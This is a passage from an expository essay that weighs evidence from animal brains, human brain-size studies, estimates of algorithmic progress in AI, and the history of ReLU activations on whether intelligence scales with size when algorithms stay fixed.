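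This does seem to happen in primates. In her chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013, edited by Striedter, Avise and Ayala), Herculano-Houzel estimates that the number of cortical neurons with long-range connections grows as the 0.84 power of the total. A cortex with ten times the neurons would have only about seven times as many long-range ones, so their share would fall by roughly 30%. A large primate brain is wired more locally than a small one, and keeping it working may have required new rules of development. Shulman's reply gives another explanation for why primate brains could grow, but it doesn't show that their algorithms stayed the same.

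He did not consider the matter settled either. He told Yudkowsky that he had once had the same worry about evolution and that the explanations he had looked into were "still not fully satisfying".

### Elephants

The elephant was Yudkowsky's best living example of a large brain without general intelligence. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in the brain of one adult male African elephant, three times the human total. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. The elephant's cortex weighed more than twice as much as a human's but had only 5.6 billion neurons, compared with 16.3 billion in a human's.

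In most mammals the cerebellum has about four neurons for every one in the cortex, but in this elephant it had 45. The extra neurons may control the trunk, which contains tens of thousands of separate muscle bundles, or process elephants' very low-pitched calls. *Larger brains and relatively smaller cerebella in Asian elephants* (2025) found that the cerebellum is about 15% larger in relative terms in African elephants, which pinch objects with the tip of the trunk, than in Asian elephants, which tend to wrap the trunk around things. This is weak evidence for the trunk explanation.

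If intelligence depends on the number of neurons in the cortex, elephants have less of the relevant hardware than humans, so they are no longer evidence that a large brain needs the right algorithm to produce high intelligence. But researchers came to prefer this measure partly because of the elephant results. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues had earlier proposed that cognitive ability follows the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum, and by that measure elephants should be far ahead of humans. There are independent reasons to give the cortex more weight, but the cerebellum also contributes to thinking, as the group acknowledges.

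The elephant's cerebellum also shows that a large animal can evolve an enormous number of additional neurons when they are useful. Most of these neurons are very small, so each may use unusually little energy. Even so, a general shortage of energy for neurons does not convincingly explain the modest number of neurons in the elephant's cortex.

Shulman suggested that elephants have less use for intelligence than people do. In people, he said, the correlation between IQ and success at work may be above 0.6 for scientists and doctors, and around 0.2 for simple manual labour. For an animal that grazes and has no hands it might be 0.1 or 0.05, which would cut the fitness return on intelligence by a factor of four to ten. But elephants are about 40 times as heavy as people. Energy use rises roughly as the two-thirds or three-quarters power of body mass, so an elephant has 12 to 16 times the energy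 budget, and each neuron uses a smaller share of it. On these rough guesses, the smaller energy share per neuron slightly outweighs the lower benefit of intelligence, so one would expect elephants to have a larger cortex than they do. Inferior software could explain the difference, but so could a small error in any of the guesses.

### Birds

Crows and parrots raise the opposite puzzle, since they behave cleverly with brains no larger than a walnut. *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016) resolved part of it by showing that the brains of parrots and songbirds, a group that includes crows, have on average twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same mass. Among the 28 species studied, a macaw, a large parrot, had the most neurons, at 3.14 billion. About 1.9 billion of them were in the pallium, the part of a bird's brain that corresponds to the cortex. A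 raven had 2.17 billion, with about 1.2 billion in the pallium.

Those pallial neuron counts match the cortical counts of many monkeys but are far below the roughly 8 billion of gorillas and orangutans. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* found that hand-raised ravens did about as well as chimpanzees and orangutans on tests designed for primates, which covered skills such as tracking hidden objects, comparing quantities and following a person's gaze. The ravens have about a seventh as many neurons in the pallium as an orangutan has in its cortex.

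The comparison already uses neuron counts, so ravens' high neuron count for their size can't explain this result. Ravens may get more out of each neuron, through better circuits or faster signals. The tests may also have been too easy to separate the species, or a bird raised by people and tested by people it knows may have an advantage. The raven result is more useful evidence that software matters than the elephant is, because here the animal with fewer neurons does as well as the one with more.

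Bird circuits differ from those of mammals in more than density. The bird pallium groups its neurons in clusters, whereas mammals have layers, though *NSF Workshop Report* (2025) describes signs of layers and columns in its sensory regions. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* describes an enlarged relay between the forebrain and the cerebellum that other birds lack. Parrots also have 1.6 neurons in the pallium for each one in the cerebellum, compared with about 1 in songbirds and 0.26 in mammals. Anatomists can't yet say how much of a parrot's intelligence comes from the new circuit and how much from the additional neurons.

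### Reptiles and dinosaurs

Kverková and colleagues counted neurons in 107 species of reptile and combined them with data on birds and mammals, for a total of 251 species. At a given body size, birds and mammals have about 20 times as many neurons as reptiles. A 90-kilogram Nile crocodile has 83 million, about half as many as a goldcrest, a songbird weighing 4.5 grams. In more than 300 million years of evolution, the researchers found only four major shifts in the relation between number of neurons and size, one each in mammals, birds, a branch of birds that includes parrots, crows and owls, and primates.

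The small number of shifts would fit a history in which rare innovations allowed brains to grow. Kverková and colleagues suggest that the innovation in early birds and mammals was warm-bloodedness. Neurons use a lot of energy even when an animal is resting, which is hard to sustain for a reptile that survives by saving energy. A warm-blooded animal already uses so much energy to keep warm that additional neurons raise its total energy use by a smaller percentage. In the toy model of brain size, this reduces the burden of each neuron without requiring a better algorithm. The naked mole-rat, a mammal with a slow metabolism and poor control of its temperature, has a density of forebrain neurons close to a reptile's, as this explanation would predict.

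Dinosaurs might then have had small brains because of their metabolism. Shulman estimated that a cold-blooded dinosaur would have had about a tenth the energy budget of a mammal of the same size, but he noted that researchers still debate how dinosaurs regulated their temperature.

Researchers also disagree about how many neurons dinosaurs had. In 2023 Herculano-Houzel estimated from the shape of fossil skulls that *Tyrannosaurus rex* had more than 3 billion neurons in its forebrain, which Popular Science's *T. rex was probably about as intelligent as a crocodile* compares with the number in a baboon. *How smart was T. rex?* (2024) repeated the estimate with different assumptions, obtained much lower numbers, and concluded that neuron counts are a poor guide to dinosaur intelligence in any case. The same team answered its critics in December 2025 in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*.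 The estimates depend heavily on whether a tyrannosaur's brain packed its neurons like a bird's or like a crocodile's, which cannot be determined from fossil skulls.

The high estimate would help Yudkowsky's argument more. A dinosaur with 3 billion forebrain neurons and no sign of monkey-level intelligence would suggest that its algorithms made poor use of them, though fossils record so little behaviour that its intelligence is hard to judge. If tyrannosaurs had only a few hundred million neurons, they provide no evidence about what a few billion would have done under the same algorithms.

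### Brain size and test scores in people

Comparing people with one another avoids some of these problems. Everyone's brain has roughly the same design, so comparing people with different brain sizes comes closer to testing the effect of scale with the algorithm held fixed.

Shulman put the correlation between brain volume and cognitive ability at 0.3 to 0.4, after correcting for the unreliability of tests. Large recent studies found somewhat lower correlations. *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (Nave, Jung and colleagues, 2019), a preregistered analysis of brain scans from 13,608 British adults, found a correlation of 0.19 between total brain volume and scores on a short reasoning test. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (Cox, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) used the same database but combined several tests into one measure of general ability to reduce noise,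 and found a correlation of 0.28.

A correlation of 0.19 accounts for about 4% of the variation in scores, and one of 0.28 for about 8%. Healthy adult brains vary in volume by about 10% around the average, so a brain 10% larger is associated with 3 or 4 more IQ points. The relation persisted when Nave and colleagues adjusted for height, age, sex and social background, which makes a causal effect of size more plausible. These figures show how IQ changes with brain size only near ordinary human sizes, not at the chimpanzee-sized brain to which Christiano extrapolated.

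Something else must explain more than 90% of the variation. Shulman cited a genetic correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and cognitive function, which also leaves most of the genetic influence unexplained. His possible explanations for the rest included mildly harmful mutations, the length of childhood, curiosity, and the motivation to follow a long chain of thought. Wiring may also matter. Scientific American describes brain-imaging studies in which people whose brain regions communicated through fewer intermediate steps tended to have higher IQs or better working memory.

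Volume is also only a proxy for neuron count. *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that nobody seems to have checked whether people with higher IQs have more neurons, perhaps because counting them requires dissolving the brain.

### Did the human brain only get bigger?

In *The human brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel (2009) calls the human brain "a linearly scaled-up primate brain". It has about as many neurons as one would expect in a primate brain of its size, and the cortex has 19% of them, a share similar to other mammals'. Her 2011 curve for primates predicts a mass of about 1.6 kilograms for a brain with 86 billion neurons, close to the real figure. The curve's data include humans, so some of this agreement is automatic. More importantly, two brains can have the same number of neurons for their mass and be wired quite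 differently.

Evidence about the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and which Yudkowsky mentioned as a sign of later changes, is disputed. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* reports that it makes up nearly 30% of the neocortex in humans, 17% in chimpanzees and about 10% in small primates. Those figures go back to the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann in the early twentieth century. Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* reports that Herculano-Houzel's group counted neurons instead and found about 8% of cortical neurons in the prefrontal region in both humans and other primates. Her group defined the region by a simple landmark, while Brodmann used the appearance of the tissue, so the results conflict less directly than they seem to.

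Genetics gives better evidence that circuits changed. SRGAP2C is a gene that only humans have, produced when an older gene was copied. In *A human-specific modifier of cortical connectivity and circuit function* (2021), Schmidt, Zhao and colleagues made mice whose cortical neurons carried it. Neurons in the upper layers of the cortex received more connections, both from nearby cells and from distant parts of the cortex, and the mice became better at learning to tell sensations apart. The gene appeared before the main growth in hominid brain size, which fits Yudkowsky's argument because it requires wiring to improve before brains grow. However, the researchers tested only one gene on one kind of task in mice, and they didn't examine whether the improvement would be greater in a larger brain.

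Other human-specific changes affect both brain size and wiring. In *A human-specific enhancer fine-tunes radial glia potency and corticogenesis*, Liu, Mosti and colleagues (2025) replaced a stretch of mouse DNA that regulates brain growth with the human version. The mice developed a larger cortex with more neurons, and their cortical regions acted more independently. A single genetic change can therefore add neurons and alter how they work together, so size and wiring need not have evolved one after the other.

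Some claims of this kind have been challenged. In 2022 Pinson, Xing and colleagues reported that the gene TKTL1 differs by one amino acid between modern humans and Neanderthals, and that the modern version produces more neurons in the developing frontal cortex. Geneticists soon pointed out that some people alive today carry the Neanderthal version, so the modern version can't be essential to a modern human mind.

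Individual human neurons are unusual too. In *Allometric rules for mammalian cortical layer 5 neuron biophysics*, Beaulieu-Laroche, Brown and colleagues (2021) recorded from large cortical neurons in ten mammal species. In nine of them, the density of the channels that carry electrical current followed a common rule. Human neurons, which came from patients having brain surgery, had a much lower density than the rule predicts. This might save energy for use elsewhere, which would be another hardware improvement, or it might change how each neuron combines its inputs. The sample did not include chimpanzees, so the change could be older than the human line.

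Human brains also take longer to mature. In *Extension of cortical synaptic development distinguishes humans from chimpanzees and macaques*, Liu, Somel and colleagues (2012) found that the activity of genes involved in forming connections in the prefrontal cortex peaked before the age of one in chimpanzees and macaques, and at around five in humans. This slower schedule gives a child years of additional experience while the connections are still forming. In an artificial network, this would be as much like adding training data as improving the algorithm.

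Much of that experience comes from other people, which complicates any comparison of adult humans with adult apes. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the tests later used on ravens to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged two and a half. The children, whose brains were already more than twice the size of a chimpanzee's, did no better than the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but much better on tasks that involved learning from others or communicating with them. Children this young have had little schooling or practice, so the result may understate what their larger brains can do. But it suggests that part of the gap between adults comes from what people learn from one another, and counting neurons cannot separate the effects of that learning from those of brain size or wiring.

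## Evidence from the historical record of AI models

Researchers often know an artificial network's size, how much data it learned from, and how much compute its training took, while biologists can only estimate such things for brains. Papers published since 2012 report many of these figures for artificial networks alongside test scores. By comparing old and new models that score equally well, researchers can work out how much compute better software has saved. Finding out whether the saving grows with scale has proved much harder.

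### Matching an old result with less compute

The simplest method is to pick an old result and measure how much compute later designs need to match it. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this for AlexNet, an image-recognition network whose success in 2012 set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time. They trained later designs from scratch and counted the operations each needed to reach the same accuracy. The best design of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute needed had halved about every 16 months.

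Designs saved compute in different ways. GoogLeNet, from 2014, needed 11 times fewer passes through the photographs, but each pass took about 2.6 times as many operations, so it used 4.3 times less compute overall. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes and half the operations per pass.

The total measured saving is sensitive to details of training. AlexNet reached almost all of its accuracy in the first 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the saving would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule by which training slows down in the later designs, and this alone often raised the measured saving two- to fourfold.

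The measured gain also depends on the accuracy target. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, object in *Revisiting algorithmic progress* that an easy target makes algorithmic improvements look smaller, because early models can soon reach it with extra compute. Improvements would also look smaller at an easy target if their benefit grew with scale. But the 44-fold figure measures the compute-equivalent gain at only one level of accuracy, so it can't show whether the gain was larger for bigger networks.

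### One trend fitted to hundreds of language models

Another method uses many models at once and fits an equation that relates their performance to their size, data and date. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) did this for image recognition and found that better algorithms doubled effective compute about every nine months. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied the approach to text. They collected results for more than 400 language models on three standard sets of text, two from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank. About 231 of the models came with enough information to use. Their equation extends a scaling law for parameters and data:

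L = A·(N·e^(g·t))^(−p) + B·(D·e^(h·t))^(−q)

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and t the time in years since a reference date. The first term is the error due to the network's limited size, and the second is the error due to limited data. The exponents p and q set how quickly each shrinks. Each year, software progress makes a parameter worth e^g times as much as before and a token e^h times as much. Because compute is proportional to N·D, effective compute grows at the rate g + h.

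In the preferred fit, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, which means it fell by a factor of about 2.7 each year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months. The conference version of the paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gives a wider 90% interval of 2 to 22 months.

Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total compute saving of about 22,000×. Later papers often quote the same figure for 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive, since no pair of models in their data shows a saving of even 10,000×. Over the same period, the compute developers used grew about a millionfold.

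Each factor's share of the improvement is the amount by which it lowers the predicted error, averaged over the orders in which the factors could be added. Larger networks and more data account for 60 to 95% of the improvement, and better algorithms for 5 to 40%, depending on which models one compares.

They also estimated what the Transformer contributed, by adding a constant to the equation that multiplies a Transformer's loss. The fitted constant lowers the loss by 4.6%. Because the fitted curve is very flat, the same reduction would otherwise take about 7 times as much compute, with a range from 3 to 46. The estimated gain hardly changes with scale, rising from 6.6 times at a budget of 10^22 operations to 7.2 times at 10^25. This follows from the equation, which gives Transformers and older networks the same exponents, so it isn't evidence that the Transformer's advantage is the same at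 every scale.

### Date and compute rise together

The same problem affects the whole estimate. The rates g and h are equal for tiny and huge networks, and p and q never change, so all progress in the equation is scale-invariant. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the exponents changed over time. Their preferred version explained about 91% of the variation in held-out results, and the alternatives explained 88 to 91%. Steady savings at every scale therefore fit the record about as well as curves that became steeper.

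Adding more models of the same kind to the data would not help much, because developers adopted better algorithms and larger budgets at the same time. The data include few old designs trained with a lot of compute. A 2014 design trained on a 2023 budget would help show whether the savings grew with scale, but nobody had such a budget in 2014.

A single invention can look like years of continuing progress. Suppose one invention raises the exponent from 0.08 to 0.10, as in the earlier example, and the field then invents nothing more. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the budgets of notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year. At that pace, effective compute grows by a factor of 4.1^(0.10/0.08), or 5.8, a year, and an analyst comparing new models with the old design would see software improving by 42% a year. After nine years the apparent improvement would be about 24-fold, all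 of it from using the same invention at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues, who tried to reconstruct the 22,000-fold figure with experiments, argue that growth in compute may explain most of the measured progress in algorithms.

The confusion can also hide the contribution of an architecture. Ho and colleagues attribute 79% of the improvement between a 2016 LSTM and a 2018 Transformer to the larger number of parameters and only about 21% to better algorithms. If an LSTM would have gained much less from the extra parameters, part of that 79% belongs to the architecture. They note that their estimate for algorithms may be too low if the Transformer made it easier to use more compute productively. This possibility is close to Yudkowsky's claim about brains, but their method cannot test it.

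### Whitfill's correction

Another weakness lies in the assumption that every laboratory has equally good algorithms at a given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that laboratories differ, and that they choose how much to spend after seeing how well their algorithms work in small tests. To isolate the effect, he keeps only the data term of the equation. In logarithms it becomes

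ln L = ln B − q·ln D − q·h·t − q·e

where e is how far a laboratory's algorithms are ahead of the average for that date. Researchers can't observe e, so they leave it out. The fit then gives an estimate of q from the size of the datasets and an estimate of q·h from the dates, and dividing the second by the first gives h, the rate of progress. If q comes out too small, h comes out too large.

The direction of the error depends on whether laboratories with better algorithms use more or less data. If they use more, the fit attributes some of the gains from algorithms to data and underestimates progress. If they use less, because good algorithms let them succeed with smaller datasets, the fit overestimates progress. Whitfill simulated both cases using the real dates and dataset sizes, with true progress set at 45% a year. A correlation of 0.5 between e and the logarithm of dataset size produced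 an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93%.

Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed put q at about 0.37, while the fit of Ho and colleagues puts it at about 0.04. Taken at face value, this means that they overstate the rate of progress about ninefold, which other researchers often round to a factor of ten. The correction applies to the yearly growth rate, so its effect on the total is drastic. If the whole rate were nine times lower, compute requirements would halve every six years or so, and the 22,000-fold saving would shrink to about threefold. (Dividing the total by nine, which would leave about 2,400, is a mistake.)

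A threefold total is hard to believe, because Hernandez and Brown found that a 2017 Transformer matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute. Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first-pass figure, since the two estimates of q could differ for many reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the range of model sizes in their data. Even so, the correction shows that a modest error in the assumed returns to scale can greatly change the estimated value of software.

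### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, tries to separate the effect of scale from that of better software. It uses three generations of Meta's open Llama models. Models within a generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in scale, so comparing them shows how much capability extra compute adds when the software stays the same. The researchers measured the slope of capability against compute in each generation and averaged the three. They then calculated how much of the improvement in frontier models this average could explain, and attributed the rest to software.

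Their central estimate is a saving of 6 times a year, but it depends heavily on the slope. Llama 2's slope gives 4 times a year, while the flatter slope of the newer Llama 3.1 gives 20. A flatter slope for a newer recipe would mean that each doubling of compute adds less capability than before, contrary to Yudkowsky's argument. However, each generation has only four models, and the researchers are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result. They also apply one slope to every model, and say they lack the data to test whether savings differ between 10^21 and 10^25 operations.

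A recent estimate from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, returns to the simpler method of following the least compute that reaches each level of capability. The figure in its title is a weighted average across those levels. *The Price of Progress* (2025) looks at the cost of running models rather than training them. It takes the fall in prices for open models, where profit margins should matter less, and removes the part due to cheaper hardware.

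In Epoch AI's February 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 paper, gave a personal best guess covering all stages of training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) pooled four estimates, giving priority to the cost of running models.

| Source | Evidence | Saving per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
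| Ho and colleagues | Loss of published language models | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Capability scores and training compute | 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI | Least compute for each capability level | 60× | 2–200× |
| *The Price of Progress* | Prices for running open models | 3× | – |
| Epoch AI | Ho's judgement, all stages of training | 10× | 2–50× |
| Tadepalli | Four pooled estimates | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× |

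The range for Ho and colleagues comes from a later recalculation with updated data. MIRI's range is centered around an overall guess of a factor of 20 a year, which is lower than the weighted average. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses a range of 2 to 6 times from a 2024 study.

Most of these researchers agree that software improvements make models several times more compute-efficient each year, but their figures don't show which kind of improvement is responsible. Ho's essay compares the language models GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, the later model should be about a million times more efficient, but their architectures don't look different enough to account for that. Ho suggests two explanations: savings that grow with scale, and better data.

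### Data or architecture

Ho and colleagues could not distinguish better data from better use of the same data, so both count as algorithmic progress in their results. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that most of the progress in recent years came from improvements in data. Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. Millidge attributes the difference to larger datasets targeted much more closely at the skills that tests measure. He offers little quantitative evidence, but he proposes training old and new designs on both old and new data to see which change helps more.

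Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a version of this experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe (the architecture and training method) and one public text dataset. They trained models on combinations of these recipes and datasets, using 10^17 to 10^19 operations per model. Losses on different texts aren't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

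At 10^19 operations, six years of improvements in data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12 (1.51 per year), and six years of improvements in recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7 (1.24 per year). Improving both together cut it by a factor of about 15 (1.57 per year), far less than the 44 that multiplying the separate factors would give. Some of what a better recipe achieves on old data may therefore be unnecessary on new data, although noise could account for part of the shortfall.

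The experiment has a narrow scope. Its oldest recipe, GPT-2, is already a Transformer, so the results leave out the switch to Transformers, the largest architectural change in the record. The choice of benchmarks also affects the balance. The Pile, a varied collection that includes legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the older web text it was meant to improve on, probably because the questions test knowledge of ordinary English web pages. The largest budget was a millionth of what Ho and colleagues considered the frontier in 2024.

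In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach reached a different balance by studying a public contest to train a small GPT-2-style network to a fixed loss as fast as possible. The contest fixes the data, so better data can't explain the improvement. Gundlach estimates that methods from the contest cut the compute needed by a factor of about 1.6 each year, counting from GPT-2 in 2019. Including data raises the factor to about 2.2. But Gundlach attributes much of the data gain to how developers used their text, since GPT-2's developers repeated a small dataset many times. Better text in the same quantity might have cut compute by a factor of only 2 to 4 over the whole period. The contest's methods cut compute by a slightly larger factor in a network of 124 million parameters than in one of 1.5 billion, so they show no sign of a benefit that grows with scale.

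If Patel and Han are right about the larger share, the historical record is much weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's argument than the 22,000-fold figure suggests. A network that learns from better text performs better with the same architecture, much as a well-educated person can do more with the same brain. In the toy model of brain size, better experience could raise cognitive output per neuron without any change in wiring, and so make a larger brain worthwhile.

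Better data could also change the returns to scale, though the direction is unclear. Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less for large networks, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well as good text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large network would have to train on the same pages many times. In that case, the 12-fold saving would shrink with scale. But Ho notes that better data could make the curve steeper. Over the year before his essay, capabilities improved without much growth in training compute, and he thinks data explains this better than scale-dependent algorithms do.

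Patel and Han still think work on architecture mattered, mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable by preventing failures that appear only in big networks or long training runs. For example, signals can explode or vanish, and memory can run out. A test at 10^19 operations shows little benefit from a change that prevents a failure at 10^24, because the older recipe still works at the smaller scale. A new recipe could therefore save almost no compute in small experiments and still determine whether a much larger network is worth building.

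## Evidence from activation functions: what ReLU changed

ReLU, one of Yudkowsky's two examples of a better neural algorithm, illustrates Patel and Han's point that some failures appear only in big networks. Before researchers adopted ReLU around 2011, adding layers often made a network harder to train without improving it.

### Why deep sigmoid networks were hard to train

Backpropagation works backwards from the error at the output, calculating how much the loss would change if each unit's output changed slightly. This quantity, the error signal, determines how much training adjusts each parameter, so a layer that receives almost no error signal hardly learns.

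Many older networks used the sigmoid, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which turns any sum s into a number between 0 and 1. A set of university lecture slides by Fleuret, *Parameter initialization*, gives the rule for passing the error signal back from one layer to the layer before it:

g(l) = Wᵀ·[σ′(s) ⊙ g(l+1)]

Here g(l) is the error signal at layer l, W holds the weights connecting layer l to the next layer, and s holds the sums in the next layer. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying unit by unit, and σ′ is the derivative, or slope, of the sigmoid.

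The slope equals σ(s)·(1 − σ(s)), which is largest at s = 0, where it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The activation function therefore cuts the error signal to a quarter or less at every layer. These factors alone shrink it to at most about a thousandth over 5 layers and about 10^−12 over 20. A higher learning rate (the size of each adjustment) doesn't solve the problem, because layers near the output still receive a strong signal and would make changes that are far too large.

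Larger weights could in principle make up for the loss by amplifying the signal fourfold at each layer. But larger weights also produce larger sums, and the sigmoid is almost flat when its input is far from zero. At s = 4 its slope is only 0.018, and researchers call such a unit saturated. The hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, has a similar shape but ranges from −1 to 1. Its slope is 1 at zero, which makes it easier to train, but falls to 0.42 at s = 1 and 0.07 at s = 2. Twenty layers with a slope of 0.42 would still reduce the signal to about 3 × 10^−8 of its original size.

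Glorot and Bengio (2010) observed in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* that researchers seem not to have trained deep networks successfully before 2006. The breakthrough that year was unsupervised pre-training, in which each layer first learns to represent its input without labels. Backpropagation then starts from useful weights instead of random ones.

### What ReLU does to the error signal

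ReLU has a slope of 1 for every positive input, however large. Along a path of active units, the activation functions therefore multiply the error signal by 1 at every layer, so they don't shrink it. For negative inputs the slope is 0, and no signal passes back through those units. The signal can still pass back through the network as long as enough units in each layer are active.

The weights still multiply the error signal, so their starting values have to suit the activation function. Suppose each layer has n units and the starting weights are random, with mean zero and variance v. If all slopes were 1, each layer would multiply the average squared error signal by n·v, and a variance of 1/n would keep it constant. With ReLU, about half the units are inactive at the start, so the multiplier is n·v/2 and keeping the signal constant takes a variance of 2/n. With a variance of 1/n, 30 layers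 would cut the squared signal by a factor of 2^30, about a billion, and the signal itself by about 30,000.

*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) tested this correction on photographs from ImageNet. In a 14-layer ReLU network it made almost no difference, with an error rate of 33.8%, compared with 33.9% under a scheme designed for older activation functions. The benefit appeared in a 30-layer network, which learned with the correction but stalled completely under the older scheme.

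ReLU also introduced the problem of "dead" units. If a unit's sum becomes negative for every training example, its output and slope are always 0, so the error signal can no longer change its incoming weights. The unit still uses compute but contributes nothing. Wikipedia's *Rectifier (neural networks)* says this typically happens when the learning rate is too high. A common remedy is leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs, so some error signal always gets through.

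A unit that outputs zero for one image but not for another is working normally. In *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011), between 68% and 83% of hidden outputs were exactly zero on average, partly because the training procedure encouraged zeros. To check whether blocked gradients did harm, Glorot and colleagues also tried softplus, a smooth version of ReLU whose slope never reaches zero. On one set of images, the error fell steadily from 17.7% to 16.4% as they made the smooth curve more like ReLU.

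### The experiments of 2011 and 2012

Glorot and colleagues compared ReLU with tanh on four image-recognition tasks. The networks had three hidden layers of 1,000 units each, except on NORB, where they had two larger layers. The researchers trained each network with and without unsupervised pre-training. The table shows the percentage of test images that each network misclassified.

| Images | ReLU | tanh | ReLU, pre-trained | tanh, pre-trained |
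|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.43 | 1.57 | 1.20 | 1.16 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 50.86 | 52.62 | 49.96 | 50.79 |
| NISTP (distorted characters) | 32.64 | 36.46 | 32.86 | 35.89 |
| NORB (toys on cluttered backgrounds) | 16.40 | 19.29 | 16.46 | 17.66 |

Without pre-training, ReLU networks made 3 to 15% fewer errors than tanh networks. Pre-training helped tanh networks on all four tasks but ReLU networks on only two, so ReLU largely removed the need for this slow extra stage of training. Pre-training still helped ReLU networks when few of the images had labels.

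These networks were too shallow to show what happens over 20 layers. In the only test that varied depth, the networks predicted one-to-five-star ratings from restaurant reviews. Going from one hidden layer to three reduced the ReLU network's typical error from 0.807 to 0.746 stars, while a three-layer tanh network had an error of 0.774. Glorot and colleagues didn't report a one-layer tanh network, so the result can't show whether ReLU gained more than tanh from the added layers.

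In the 2012 AlexNet paper, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained two small four-layer networks on CIFAR-10, one with ReLU and one with tanh. The ReLU network reached a fixed training error about six times faster. This is roughly a compute-equivalent gain of 6, but it was measured at a single network size and only for training error. Lecture slides from ISTA, an Austrian research institute, explain that saturated units make vanishing signals more likely and that the exponential function in the older activations takes longer to compute.

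AlexNet itself was much larger, with eight layers, 650,000 neurons and 60 million parameters. A sixfold speedup could decide whether training a network of that size was practical in 2012. In that year's ImageNet contest its error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, but this is weak evidence about ReLU in particular because AlexNet also benefited from fast graphics processors and from dropout, a method of preventing a network from memorising its training examples.

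### Deep networks without ReLU

Researchers have found several other ways to train deep networks. Before ReLU became standard, Glorot and Bengio proposed starting weights that made deep tanh networks easier to train. On a dataset of simple shapes, a five-layer tanh network with these weights had an error rate of 50.5%, compared with 59.5% for a support vector machine, a rival method at the time.

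*Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* (Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli, 2017) took this idea further. The error signal at a layer is a list of numbers, one for each unit. A network can preserve the signal's average strength while greatly amplifying some combinations of these numbers and almost erasing others. A network has dynamical isometry when it preserves the strength of nearly every combination.

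Pennington and colleagues achieved it by using orthogonal weights, which rotate a signal without stretching it, and keeping tanh units near zero, where their slope is close to 1. ReLU networks cannot reach this condition with random orthogonal weights, because about half the units have a slope of 0 however small the weights are, and the resulting distortion builds up with depth. By their formula, the largest amplification in a ReLU network with orthogonal weights is roughly the square root of e·L, where L is the number of layers, or about 23-fold at 200 layers.

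They then trained networks with 200 layers of 400 units on CIFAR-10, using four different optimizers and tuning the learning rate in each case. The tanh networks with small orthogonal weights learned several orders of magnitude faster than the ReLU networks. In AlexNet's four-layer test, ReLU was faster than tanh, so which activation function trains faster depends on the depth and the starting weights.

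*Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs* (Xiao, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to convolutional networks, the kind used for images. With tanh units and suitable starting weights, networks of 10,000 layers reached 99% accuracy on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10. They needed no more passes through the data than networks of 1,250 layers. *Sparser, Better, Deeper, Stronger* (2024) extends the approach to networks with most of their connections removed and describes 1,000-layer tanh networks of this kind. *Robust Weight Initialization for Tanh Neural Networks with Fixed Point Analysis* (2024) proposes starting weights that work across many network sizes without normalization.

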